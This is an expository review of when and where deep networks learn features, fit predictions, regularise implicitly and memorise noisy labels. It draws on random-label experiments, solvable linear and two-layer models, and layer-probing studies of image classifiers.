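# What deep networks learn at different stages of training

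## The four kinds of learning and the claim about them

A deep neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in a sequence of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's outputs using its own weights, applies a simple nonlinear operation and passes on the results, which are called activations. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. Image classifiers and language models are both made this way.

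Four things appear to happen as a network trains. It builds internal features, it fits predictions to them, the optimiser steers it towards some solutions rather than others, and it memorises accidental details of the training data. Researchers have argued that some of these happen at different times or in different parts of the network. No single paper seems to argue this for all four, so the full claim combines arguments that different people have defended with different kinds of evidence.

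### How a network trains

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe a deep learning system by four ingredients: the architecture (how the layers fit together), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a single number that is high when the outputs are far from their targets and close to zero when they match. The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent. The gradient has one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. One step of training is then

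new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. One full pass through the training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many.

Training error is a network's error on the examples it was trained on, and test error is its error on examples that played no part in training. The lower the test error, the better the network generalises. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights from one moment in training, so researchers can use a series of checkpoints to see what changed and when. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. In their view, the process is hard to understand because its ingredients interact in such complicated ways.

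### One classifier, four kinds of learning

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Suppose 5,000 of the photographs have wrong labels, including a photograph of a cat labelled "truck". Researchers often add such errors, called label noise, on purpose so that they know which labels are wrong. Human annotators also make them by accident. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) used a version of CIFAR-10 with real human labelling errors, and found that networks memorised more easily with these errors than with artificial ones.

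Representation learning changes the network's internal activations so that useful properties of the input are easier to read out. Before training, hardly anything in the activations corresponds neatly to fur or wheels. After training, a linear probe (a linear classifier that takes the activations as input) may be able to pick out furry animals.

Prediction fitting means adjusting how existing features map to outputs so that the outputs match the training targets. Even if fur and pointed ears are easy to read from the activations, the network still has to connect them to the output for "cat". An experimenter can isolate prediction fitting by training only the last layer and freezing the rest.

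Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure rather than from a penalty in the loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and fits its single training example exactly when w₁ + w₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). But each gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, so a run that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest weights, even though the loss has no term for small weights. Theodosis gives the general argument for linear regression in *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*. Every SGD update adds some multiple of a training input to the weights, so a run that starts at or near zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest norm (the length of the weight vector).

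In noise memorisation, the network fits details that are specific to single training examples and do not help on new ones. The cat labelled "truck" is the obvious case. Little in the other 49,999 photographs suggests that this picture shows a truck, so to fit the label the network has to use something peculiar to the picture, perhaps a patch of background.

These four kinds of learning can overlap because the terms describe different aspects of training. Representation learning and prediction fitting differ in where the network changes, noise memorisation concerns what it fits, and implicit regularisation concerns why it reached one fit rather than another. For example, if a change in the last layer makes the network classify the mislabelled cat as a "truck", that change is both prediction fitting and noise memorisation.

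### Networks that fit random labels

Researchers usually explained low test error by limits on what the family of models could express, or by explicit regularisers such as weight decay, which penalises large weights. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) challenged both explanations with an experiment. It replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks on the same images with the same settings.

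The networks fitted the random labels. The figures below are for versions of Inception, an image-recognition architecture, without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

| Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% |

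The 9.78% is about what guessing would give with ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, so at 95.20% the network had fitted over a million arbitrary labels. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than on true ones. One exception was AlexNet, an older architecture, which failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was on. Still, the regularisers seemed to help modestly at most. On true CIFAR-10 labels, random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%.

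Only the labels differ between the first two rows of the table. The architecture, number of weights, optimiser and training accuracy are the same, so none of these alone can explain why one network succeeds on new photographs and the other fails. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 images, that is roughly 102,000 weights, and their small Inception had 1.65 million.

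In the case closest to the running example, they corrupted only some of the labels. The networks again fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while the test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the share of random labels grew. At the levels in between, a network had evidently learned something real about the photographs and also fitted the wrong labels, so it is tempting to ask when it did each, and with which weights.

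The experiment doesn't answer that, because it shows only what networks can fit, not how they fit data whose labels are mostly right. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of later work, describes a search for implicit biases towards simple functions, some due to the architecture and others to the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues had already considered the small-norm preference from the two-weight example and thought it was only a small part of the explanation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of a linear method even though the norm of its solution rose from about 220 to 390. They also suspected that ordinary learning and memorisation are "deeply intertwined", which would make it hard to assign them to separate parts.

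### Three things called memorisation

Much of the disagreement in this area is hard to follow because "memorisation" has several meanings. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found no widely adopted definition and noted that many papers use the word to mean just "learning" or "fitting".

In experiments with label noise, memorisation means fitting a wrong label. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measures it with two fractions, both computed over only the corrupted examples. The memorised fraction is the share for which the network predicts the wrong label from the training set, and the retained fraction is the share for which it still predicts the true class. If the classifier in the running example has a memorised fraction of 0.1 and a retained fraction of 0.8, it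 gives 500 of the 5,000 mislabelled photographs their wrong labels and classifies 4,000 correctly despite theirs. Some ordinary mistakes will match the wrong label by chance, so the memorised fraction needs to be corrected for this.

A network can also memorise a rare example whose label is correct. Imagine that the training set contains exactly one hairless cat. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines the memorisation of a label by comparing training with and without the example:

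memorisation = P(correct on the example after training with it) − P(correct on the example after training without it),

where "correct" means agreement with the label in the training set, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The mislabelled cat and the hairless cat can both score close to 1. The difference is that fitting the hairless cat may help with future hairless cats.

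Feldman argues that a learner can't learn the useful kind without the rest. He treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, many so rare that only one member appears among the n training examples. Fitting that member improves accuracy on future members if the subpopulation's frequency is around 1/n, but gains almost nothing if the subpopulation is far rarer. The learner cannot tell which case it is in from a single member. In his numerical illustration, with 50,000 examples and frequencies that fall off as word frequencies do, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. A learner that does not fit these has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

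This is a theoretical model, and Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the same effect in real networks. They trained thousands of networks on random 70% subsets of the data and compared networks trained with a given example to networks trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size. The high-scoring examples were a mixture of atypical and mislabelled photographs, so a high score alone does not show that a network has memorised noise.

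With language models, "memorisation" usually means reproducing text word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string extractable if the model produces it as the most likely continuation of the words that preceded it in the training data. Its example is a phone number that the model completes after "My phone number is". *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that two large Llama models appear to have memorised the majority of several books. Short strings are weaker evidence, because a model may be able to predict them without having memorised them. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Ho, Lemley and Liang, 2026) therefore uses text from outside the training data as a baseline. In a test of ten-token endings from Wikipedia (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model OLMo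 2 32B reproduced endings outside its training data about 24% as often as endings it had trained on.

A finding about one of these kinds of learning may not apply to the others. For example, memorizing a famous passage that recurs in many documents helps a model predict text, but memorizing the wrong label "truck" for an image of a cat is useless.

### Timing, location and division

The claim that different kinds of learning can be told apart has three versions, listed here from weakest to strongest. The timing claim is that the kinds of learning peak at different moments in training. The location claim is that they occur in different components, where a component may be a layer, a neuron, an attention head (a unit in language models that moves information between positions in the text) or a direction in weight space. The division claim is that it should be possible to divide a trained network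 so that each component has one job.

Evidence about when a network learns something is not evidence about where in the network it is learned. Theodosis connects the two. He reports that networks learn simple features first and that simple features tend to be in the lower layers, and concludes that the lower layers learn earlier. The measurements he cites mostly agree, although the two layers nearest the output also settle very early. But suppose that the classifier calls the mislabelled cat a cat at an early checkpoint and a truck at a late one. The same last layer could have fitted the correct labels first and the wrong ones afterwards. *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?* (2024) describes an early phase in which correct labels dominate. It also describes a separate finding, consistent with the first, that a small set of neurons dispersed across the layers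 can be responsible for memorised examples.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues make the location claim most plainly in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022). They trained networks on random labels, as in the 2016 experiment, but added data augmentation, so at each step the network saw freshly cropped, flipped, recoloured or blended versions of the photographs. Each network had a large encoder followed by a small two-layer projector. To test the encoder, they classified new photographs by comparing the encoder's activations on them with its activations on correctly labelled photographs. On CIFAR-10 this gave 76.2% accuracy, against 40.6% before any training and 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation. The projector had fitted the random labels perfectly. This separation between encoder and projector depends on the training recipe, since without augmentation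 the damage reached well into the encoder.

Feldman and Zhang came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They took a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, froze everything below the last layer, and retrained only that layer with and without particular examples. The memorisation scores no longer identified the memorised examples, which suggests that most of the memorisation was already in the frozen layers. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) cites work supporting both of these answers, and work supporting the scattered neurons. Some of the conflict may be only apparent. Retraining the final layer would miss anything stored in the layer just before it, which in the augmentation experiment belongs to the projector. Feldman and Zhang's scores also cover rare but correctly labelled examples, while the other team studied random labels.

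Even a settled answer about location would leave the division claim open. If wrong labels mostly end up in the last layers, those layers may still do much of the work of fitting the right ones, and removing them would destroy both. (Assigning jobs to components raises further difficulties of its own.)

Implicit regularisation may not fit into such a division. In the two-weight example, the preference for small weights came from the starting point and the direction of the steps. If the same model starts at (3, 0), with the same data and loss, it ends at (2.5, −0.5), an equally perfect fit with larger weights. The preference leaves traces in the final weights, but it is not stored in either w₁ or w₂. To remove it, an experimenter would have to retrain the model differently.

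## What solvable models predict about the order of learning

For some very simple networks, theorists can write down equations that describe the whole course of training and solve them, or at least prove how the solutions behave. These networks have a single hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) and train on artificial data, so the theorist knows exactly which parts of the data are useful. They are very different from a real image classifier, but they give definite predictions about what a network learns first and make it easier to see which assumptions those predictions depend on.

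### Strong patterns before weak ones

A linear network leaves out the nonlinear step, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. Adding a hidden layer doesn't let the network compute anything new, but it changes how the network learns. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out how learning changes.

What the network learns depends on the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how much the two vary together. For example, if the inputs identify living things and the outputs are their properties, a strong pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weak one might separate canaries from robins.

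The network picks up a pattern through two weights: p, from the pattern's inputs to the hidden layer, and q, from the hidden layer to the pattern's outputs. When the learning rate is small, gradient descent gives

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq).

The product a = pq is the learned strength, meaning how much of the pattern the network reproduces. If p and q start out equal, they stay equal, and the two equations combine into

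τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

Here t is the number of passes through the training set, τ is 1 divided by the learning rate, and da/dt is the speed at which the learned strength grows. The factor s − a is the part of the pattern that the network still has to learn. The factor a appears because the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weight, so when both weights are tiny, neither can grow quickly. Starting from a small value a₀, the solution is

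a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀).

This is an S-shaped curve, with a long flat start, a sudden rise and then a levelling off at s. It reaches half of its final height at

t = (τ/2s) · ln(s/a₀ − 1).

Suppose each pattern starts at strength a₀ = 0.001. A pattern with s = 3 reaches half strength at (τ/6) · ln 2999, or about 1.3τ, while a pattern with s = 0.3 takes (τ/0.6) · ln 299, or about 9.5τ. When the strong pattern reaches half strength, the weak one has only grown to about 0.002. At that point the network would appear to have learned only the strong pattern, although the same rule governs both.

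The order comes from having two layers. With no hidden layer and the same data, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and a network starting from zero would learn each pattern to half its final value in about 0.7τ, however strong the pattern is.

The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which a common preprocessing step called whitening can arrange. It also assumes that the starting weights are small, balanced between the layers, and arranged so that the patterns don't interfere with each other. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that linear networks with small random starting weights followed the formula fairly closely. So did a nonlinear network on the same task, though the researchers thought this probably depended on the task.

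The model predicts that representation learning and prediction fitting happen at the same time for any one pattern, rather than features coming first. The weight p does the representation learning, and q does the prediction fitting. Because p² − q² never changes during training, the two weights grow in step and finish together if they start equal.

### Why random labels are slow to learn

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) extended the model to noisy data. A small linear network, the teacher, generates outputs from a few patterns, and the experimenter adds random noise to those outputs. A larger linear network, the student, then trains on the noisy data. The noise creates false patterns, because in a finite dataset it always correlates with some inputs by chance.

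With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the sizes in their simulations, the noise patterns have strengths between about 0.29 and 1.71. A teacher pattern with a true strength of 3 appears in the training data with a strength of about 3.25, because the noise inflates it. The learning curve above, with a₀ = 0.001, then gives this timetable:

| Pattern in the training data | Strength | Reaches half strength at |
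|---|---|---|
| The teacher's pattern | 3.25 | 1.2τ |
| The strongest noise pattern | 1.71 | 2.2τ |
| The weakest noise pattern | 0.29 | 9.7τ |

The test error falls as the student learns the teacher's pattern, then rises as it learns the noise. A student with random starting weights learns both slightly later. The loss does not favour the teacher's pattern over the noise, so the low test error achieved by stopping training at the right moment is due to implicit regularisation.

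But the student learns patterns in order of strength, not usefulness. A teacher pattern with a true strength of 1 would appear in the data with a strength of about 1.73, so the student would learn it at almost the same time as the strongest noise pattern. If the pattern's true strength is below about 0.84, the noise hides it completely, and the student can't recover it from the strongest patterns in the data at any stage of training.

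Noise slightly tilts the direction of even the strong pattern, so the test error is lowest if the student learns it to a strength of about 2.75. Gradient descent passes that value at about 1.5τ and continues towards 3.25. If the teacher also has weaker patterns, the student may be overfitting the strong one while it is still learning the weaker ones. Lampinen and Ganguli describe an algorithm that sets the strength of each pattern separately, and they prove that it does at least as well as gradient descent stopped at the best time.

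The same reasoning explains why random labels take longer to learn. The squared strengths of the patterns add up to the total variance of the outputs. Replacing the outputs with random numbers of the same variance keeps this total the same but spreads it over many patterns. For example, a dataset without noise might have a single pattern of strength 3, whose square is 9. If that total were spread evenly over 50 patterns, each would have a strength of √(9/50), or about 0.42, and would take about 7.1τ to reach half strength instead of 1.3τ. Random data would not spread the variance quite so evenly, but even the strongest pattern would be much weaker than the original one.

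The student still fits the random outputs if it has enough hidden neurons, because every learned strength eventually reaches its target. This agrees with the 2016 experiment on random labels.

Lampinen and Ganguli also trained nonlinear networks with one and three hidden layers on these tasks. The test error again fell in steps, levelled off and then rose, but it started to rise earlier than in linear networks. They suggest that in a nonlinear network the noise patterns can "stow away" on strong signal patterns it has already learned. If so, the learning of signal and noise is separated more cleanly in time in the linear theory than in the networks people use.

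### A shared signal and private noise

*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that is closer than linear networks with numerical outputs to a classifier that has to deal with a cat labelled "truck". Each input has two patches. One contains the signal, a fixed vector μ multiplied by the true class y, which is +1 or −1. The other contains a random vector ξᵢ that is unique to example i and unrelated to its class. In the running example, μ would be whatever cat photographs have in common, and ξᵢ would be the background of one photograph. The experimenter then flips some labels at random.

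The network has one layer of trained neurons. Half of them add to the output for class +1 and half to the output for class −1, with fixed output weights. Each neuron takes the dot product of its weight vector w with each patch and passes on the result if it is positive.

As in linear regression, each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, which here means some multiple of μ and some multiple of each ξᵢ. So after any number of steps, the weight vector is

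w(t) = w(0) + jγ · μ/‖μ‖² + Σᵢ ρᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²,

where j is the class that the neuron supports. The number γ is the signal coefficient, and there is one noise coefficient ρᵢ for each training example. If the vectors have many more entries than there are examples, the random vectors are almost perpendicular to μ and to each other. Then γ is roughly how strongly the neuron responds to the signal, and ρᵢ is roughly how strongly it responds to the private noise of example i. Signal learning is growth in γ, and noise memorisation is growth in the ρᵢ.

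One of their simulations shows why the signal coefficient γ can grow faster than the noise coefficients. It used 100 training examples, 10% of them with wrong labels, with ‖μ‖² equal to 400 and ‖ξᵢ‖² about 2,000. At first, a single example adds five times as much to its own noise coefficient as to γ. But a neuron responds to the signal in about 50 examples, all from one class. About 45 have correct labels and increase γ, while about 5 have wrong labels and reduce it. The net contribution to γ is 40 × 400 = 16,000, compared with 2,000 for each noise coefficient, so γ initially grows about eight times as fast.

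*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* gives a similar explanation for the advantage of shared structure in general, which is that such structure applies to more examples and so gets more frequent and more consistent updates.

The coefficients also determine which examples the network fits. Define the margin as the output in favour of the label in the training set, so that a positive margin means that the network predicts that label. Up to a small error,

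margin of a correctly labelled example ≈ average of (γ + ρᵢ),

margin of a mislabelled example ≈ average of (ρᵢ − γ),

where the averages are over neurons. The signal and the noise work together on a correct label and against each other on a wrong one. The network fits the wrong label only when the average noise coefficient for that example overtakes the average signal coefficient.

Han and colleagues proved that training has two stages. At the end of the early stage, γ is larger than every noise coefficient, and the network assigns every example to its true class, including the mislabelled ones. In the terms used earlier, the retained fraction is 1 and the memorised fraction is 0. If training stops there, the test error is close to zero.

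In the late stage, the gradient from the correctly labelled examples shrinks because the network already fits them. The mislabelled examples still have a high loss, so their gradients keep increasing their own noise coefficients and pushing the signal coefficient γ down. γ may fall for a while, but it stays positive. By the time the training loss is close to zero, a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples have noise coefficients that outweigh the signal, and the network predicts their wrong labels. In the simulation, accuracy on the mislabelled examples first dropped to zero and then climbed. An image classifier trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with flipped labels showed the same two stages.

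Despite what the stage names may suggest, memorisation is already well under way by the end of the early stage, though it hasn't changed any predictions yet. The noise coefficients are still smaller than γ by then, but they are not negligible, because the theorem gives both a constant size that does not shrink as the problem grows.

The theorem about the late stage also gives a lower bound on the test error of half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities, which would be 5% if 10% of the labels in each class are wrong. But this bound depends on an unusual choice of test data, in which each input contains the private noise of some training example plus some fresh noise. This is like testing the classifier on new cats photographed in front of backgrounds from the training set. The authors justify this choice as a model of spurious features that appear in both training and test data, which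 is reasonable, but the result doesn't show that memorised noise would cause as much error on inputs with entirely new backgrounds.

### When the network memorises noise first

The early stage depends on the signal being strong enough. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied a similar network on similar data, with a weaker signal and all labels correct, and found the opposite order.

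The neurons use a smoothed activation function that is almost flat for small positive inputs and linear above a threshold. A neuron that responds weakly to a feature therefore gets a very small gradient for it, and the response grows faster as it gets stronger. Whichever coefficient reaches the threshold first has a large advantage.

Leaving out factors that affect both equally, the signal coefficient needs a time proportional to 1/‖μ‖^q to reach the threshold, where the power q (at least 3) describes how flat the activation function is near zero. A noise coefficient needs a time proportional to n/‖ξ‖^q, where n is the number of examples, because only one example contributes to it. So the noise gets there first if

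(‖ξ‖/‖μ‖)^q > n,

up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 examples and q = 3, the noise patch would have to be more than about ten times as long as the signal.

In this regime, the noise coefficients grow until the network fits every training example. By then the loss is close to zero and the gradient is tiny, so the signal coefficient stays close to its starting size. The training loss can become arbitrarily small while the test loss stays above 0.1. With small enough starting weights, the test error also stays above 11% once the network has memorised the noise.

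Their simulations show a more gradual change. Networks trained by gradient descent on 1,000 examples reached a test accuracy of nearly 100% when the noise patches were about 4 times as long as the signal, about 95% when they were about 13 times as long, and about 75% when they were about 22 times as long. These networks did not meet all of the theorem's conditions. The authors credit Cao and co-authors (2022) with finding the thresholds that determine whether a network of this type learns the signal or the noise.

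The order of learning depends on the optimiser as well as on the data and the architecture. The paper is mainly about a privacy technique that adds random noise to every gradient step. In the hardest of the three cases, this noise raised test accuracy from 75% to 95%, because the random steps carry some neurons past the flat part of the activation function, which allows the signal coefficient to grow.

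In these models, networks learn the signal first and memorise the noise later when the signal is strong enough and enough examples share it. Otherwise, a network can memorise the noise first and then learn very little else.

### Overfitting takes longer in wide networks

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, let both layers train and asked how the timing depends on the width m, the number of hidden neurons. In their main example, the correct output depends on a single hidden direction in the input, and the training outputs also contain random noise. The network has to find that direction among many. If the output weights start at a size that doesn't depend on m, training goes through three periods:

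| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to a constant that doesn't depend on m | The first layer finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together. |
| Between that constant and about m | Training error falls slowly. Test error stays roughly the same. |
| From about m onwards | Training error falls to zero. Test error rises. |

Overfitting starts later than feature learning because the output weights have to grow first. A theorem Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 limits how well such a network can fit pure noise, and the limit rises in proportion to the average size of the output weights. When the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of weights, the output weights must reach about √m, where m is the number of hidden neurons, before the network can fit the noise completely. After the network has found the hidden direction, they grow at a rate of only about 1/m, so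 they take a time of about m to make much difference. In a network with 10,000 hidden neurons, they would have to become about 100 times larger, and overfitting would start thousands of times later than feature learning.

According to this theory, wider networks start to overfit later when the ratio of examples to weights is held fixed, which means that the wider networks also have more data.

The third period adds noise to the learned features and also weakens them. The first layer's alignment with the hidden direction shrinks to about 1/√m, and the test error rises to that of a method whose features don't depend on the data. Montanari and Urbani call this "feature unlearning". It doesn't happen in the signal-and-noise model, because the signal coefficient stays positive to the end. Both theories predict that memorisation comes late, but they differ on what it does to the features.

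If the output weights start at about √m instead, the network can fit noise from the beginning or close to it, and it skips some or all of the feature-learning period. In the main example, it learns only the best linear approximation to the correct function before it overfits. The separation in time therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of starting weights.

Most of these results come from a method borrowed from statistical physics, applied to an approximation that replaces the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions, so they are not proofs about the original network. In simulations, real two-layer networks trained by SGD followed the predictions well. Montanari and Urbani proved a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4). This bound is only 10 for a network with m = 10,000 neurons,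 while the approximation predicts that overfitting starts at around 10,000. The proof shows that overfitting comes later in wider networks of this kind, but estimates of the delay's length rely on the approximation and the simulations.

### Features first, classifier second

These results are mostly about signal and noise. In a separate line of work, Shi, Wei and Liang (2022) proved in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* that, in one setting, networks learn features before they fit predictions.

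In their model, each input is a combination of patterns from a large dictionary. The label is determined by how many of a small set of k relevant patterns are present, for example by whether that number is odd. The other patterns are background. The network has one hidden layer, and training updates both layers of weights.

The proof has three parts. In the first gradient step, each hidden neuron's weights move towards the relevant patterns and hardly at all towards any single background pattern, because each relevant pattern is correlated with the label on its own. But there may be so many background patterns that their small contributions add up and outweigh the useful ones. The second step increases the useful contributions relative to the background ones. The remaining steps fit an accurate classifier to the resulting features.

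In a simulation where five of 100 patterns were relevant, a classifier trained on the network's features after one step had a test accuracy of about 52%, hardly better than guessing. One trained on the features after two steps had an accuracy of about 100%. This is good evidence that useful features can form very quickly, long before the network's own output uses them.

But the choice of step sizes largely imposes the order. In the first step, the penalty on large weights is set to exactly the value that cancels the random starting weights, so the hidden layer afterwards consists only of the gradient. The first step is also small enough that the network's output stays short of its targets on most inputs, which holds prediction fitting back. From the third step on, the learning rate is

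η = k²/(T·m^(1/3)), with T = m^(4/3) steps in total,

where the network has 2m hidden neurons. Adding up all of these later steps gives a total of about k²/m^(1/3). The theorem also needs m to be at least of the order of k¹². For k = 5, that is about 244 million, and the later learning rates then add up to at most about 0.04, spread over more than 100 billion steps. (The simulation used m = 300.)

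Each hidden neuron's weights therefore stay close to their values at the end of the second step. The output can still change a great deal, because it adds up the small changes in hundreds of millions of output weights. The proof relies on the features being almost fixed, because fitting the classifier is then close to a convex problem, which is much easier to analyse. The proof shows that two steps can be enough to find good features, and that gradient descent can then fit a classifier to them. It doesn't show that ordinary training, with similar learning rates throughout, would learn the features and fit the classifier in separate stages.

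The other models give some reason to doubt that it would. In the linear network, the two layers grow in step. In Montanari and Urbani's first period, both layers change substantially while the network finds the hidden direction. The proof also uses the average loss over all possible inputs instead of a finite training set. There are therefore no individual examples to memorise, so the proof doesn't address when memorisation happens.

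### Directions in weight space

In the signal-and-noise model, the same neurons carry both the signal and the noise, so removing a neuron would remove some of each. At the end of the early stage, every neuron has a substantial signal coefficient. It also has substantial noise coefficients for roughly half of the examples with its class's label, those whose noise it responded to before training. The theory separates signal from noise by when each is learned and by direction within each neuron's weight vector (μ for the signal and the ξᵢ for the noise).

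In principle, subtracting the noise part from every weight vector would remove the network's memory of the wrong labels but leave it able to recognise the classes. This is easy in the solvable model because μ and the ξᵢ are chosen in advance. Photographs have no labels marking which pixels are signal, so nobody can read these directions off a real classifier in the same way.

Similarly, in the linear network, each pattern occupies one direction in the hidden layer, but the equations don't determine which direction. Rotating the whole hidden layer and adjusting the output weights to match changes the mixture of patterns each neuron carries but leaves the learning curves the same.

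Montanari and Urbani's results come closest to giving one layer a separate role, because the network overfits only after the output weights grow. Their theory predicts that a network whose output weights were kept small enough would never fit the noise completely. But the output layer only determines how much noise the network can fit. If its weights are fixed at a large enough size, the first layer can fit the noise by itself, so the layer that learned the features can also contain all the details of the individual examples.

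## When layers form features and when they fit predictions

Whether a network learns features before it fits predictions depends on which solvable model is used. In the linear network the two develop together, while in the two-step proof by Shi, Wei and Liang the features come first. To study this in real image classifiers, researchers save checkpoints during training and examine the activations. Some measure how similar a layer's activations are at two points in training, and others train a simple classifier, called a probe, to test what can be predicted from them.

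### Similarity scores and probes

Comparing two versions of a layer neuron by neuron doesn't work well, because a layer can spread the same information over its neurons in many ways. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relationships between inputs instead. The experimenter passes the same m photographs through both versions of the layer. For each version, the dot products between the activations for every pair of photographs make an m × m table, in which similar photographs have high entries. After shifting both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, the score is

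CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖).

Here K and L are the two tables, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or scaling them all by the same factor does not change it.

Suppose a layer is tested on four photographs: a cat by day, a cat at night, a truck by day and a truck at night. At an early checkpoint, the layer has one active neuron, which gives +1 for cats and −1 for trucks. If that neuron later gives +1 for day and −1 for night instead, the CKA between the checkpoints is 0. If it stays the same and a second neuron starts giving +1 for day and −1 for night, the CKA is about 0.71. If the second neuron's activations are a tenth as large, the CKA is 0.99995, although a probe could still tell day from night perfectly. CKA gives most weight to the features with the largest activations, so a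 layer can learn something new while its CKA with the earlier checkpoint stays close to 1.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer and trained it to predict the class without changing the network. They tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. This image network has 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The probe's error on new photographs was 99% on the raw pixels, 88% after the third block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last.

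A later layer can't hold more information about the photograph than the layer before it, because it computes everything from that layer. The error falls because each block rearranges the information into a form that a linear classifier can use more easily, which is what representation learning means here. Alain and Bengio point out that the loss directly pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable, so the steady improvement in the earlier layers is a by-product.

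They also probed a small network on MNIST before any training. The probe's error was about 8% on the pixels and about 2% on the untrained network's activations. Random weights followed by a nonlinear step can already make digits easier to tell apart, so a probe's accuracy is weak evidence of learning unless the experimenter also probes an untrained network.

### Lower layers often settle first

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and compared the layers throughout training with their final versions. They used an older similarity score than CKA. It keeps the directions that account for 99% of the variation in each version's activations, lines up the two sets as well as possible, and averages the correlations. Unlike CKA, it counts all the matched directions equally. The layers nearest the input reached their final form first,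 and the later ones broadly followed in order, except for the very top layers.

This measures when a layer stops changing, which may be long after it becomes useful. The order may also partly reflect how networks are built, because each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below. If the lower layer's activations are still changing, the upper layer's usually will be too, even if the upper layer's weights have settled.

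Raghu and colleagues' Freeze Training experiment is better evidence. They stopped updating the layers one at a time from the bottom up, so the third layer of a ten-layer network would stop learning 30% of the way through training. This saved computation, and test accuracy seemed, if anything, to improve. The lower layers evidently didn't need the later updates. But the upper layers also trained from the start, so the experiment doesn't show that they begin learning only after the lower ones have learned.

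These were both convolutional networks. Sharon and Dar, in *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, compared a ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, which cuts a photograph into patches and repeatedly exchanges information between them. They trained for 4,000 epochs, long after the networks had fitted the training data, and mostly used a small constant learning rate so that changes in the rate wouldn't create phases. For each layer, they then calculated the CKA between its activations at many pairs of epochs. A phase appears as a stretch of epochs whose activations resemble each other more than they resemble those from other epochs.

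The layers of the vision transformer changed together, with abrupt transitions. In the ResNet-18, the stretches matched the phases of training in some layers, such as the first, but not in others. The phases were also clearer with SGD than with Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. The differences between the two networks suggest that bottom-up settling depends on the architecture. Sharon and Dar attribute the transformer's behaviour to skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, but ResNets have them too, so they can't be the whole explanation.

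According to Sharon and Dar, a network first learns general features, then memorises mislabelled and atypical examples, and then keeps changing after it has fitted all the training examples. The CKA diagrams agree with their boundary between learning and memorisation, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they placed the boundary by hand, partly by looking at the diagrams. They set the later boundary independently, at the epoch where the training error first falls below 0.1%.

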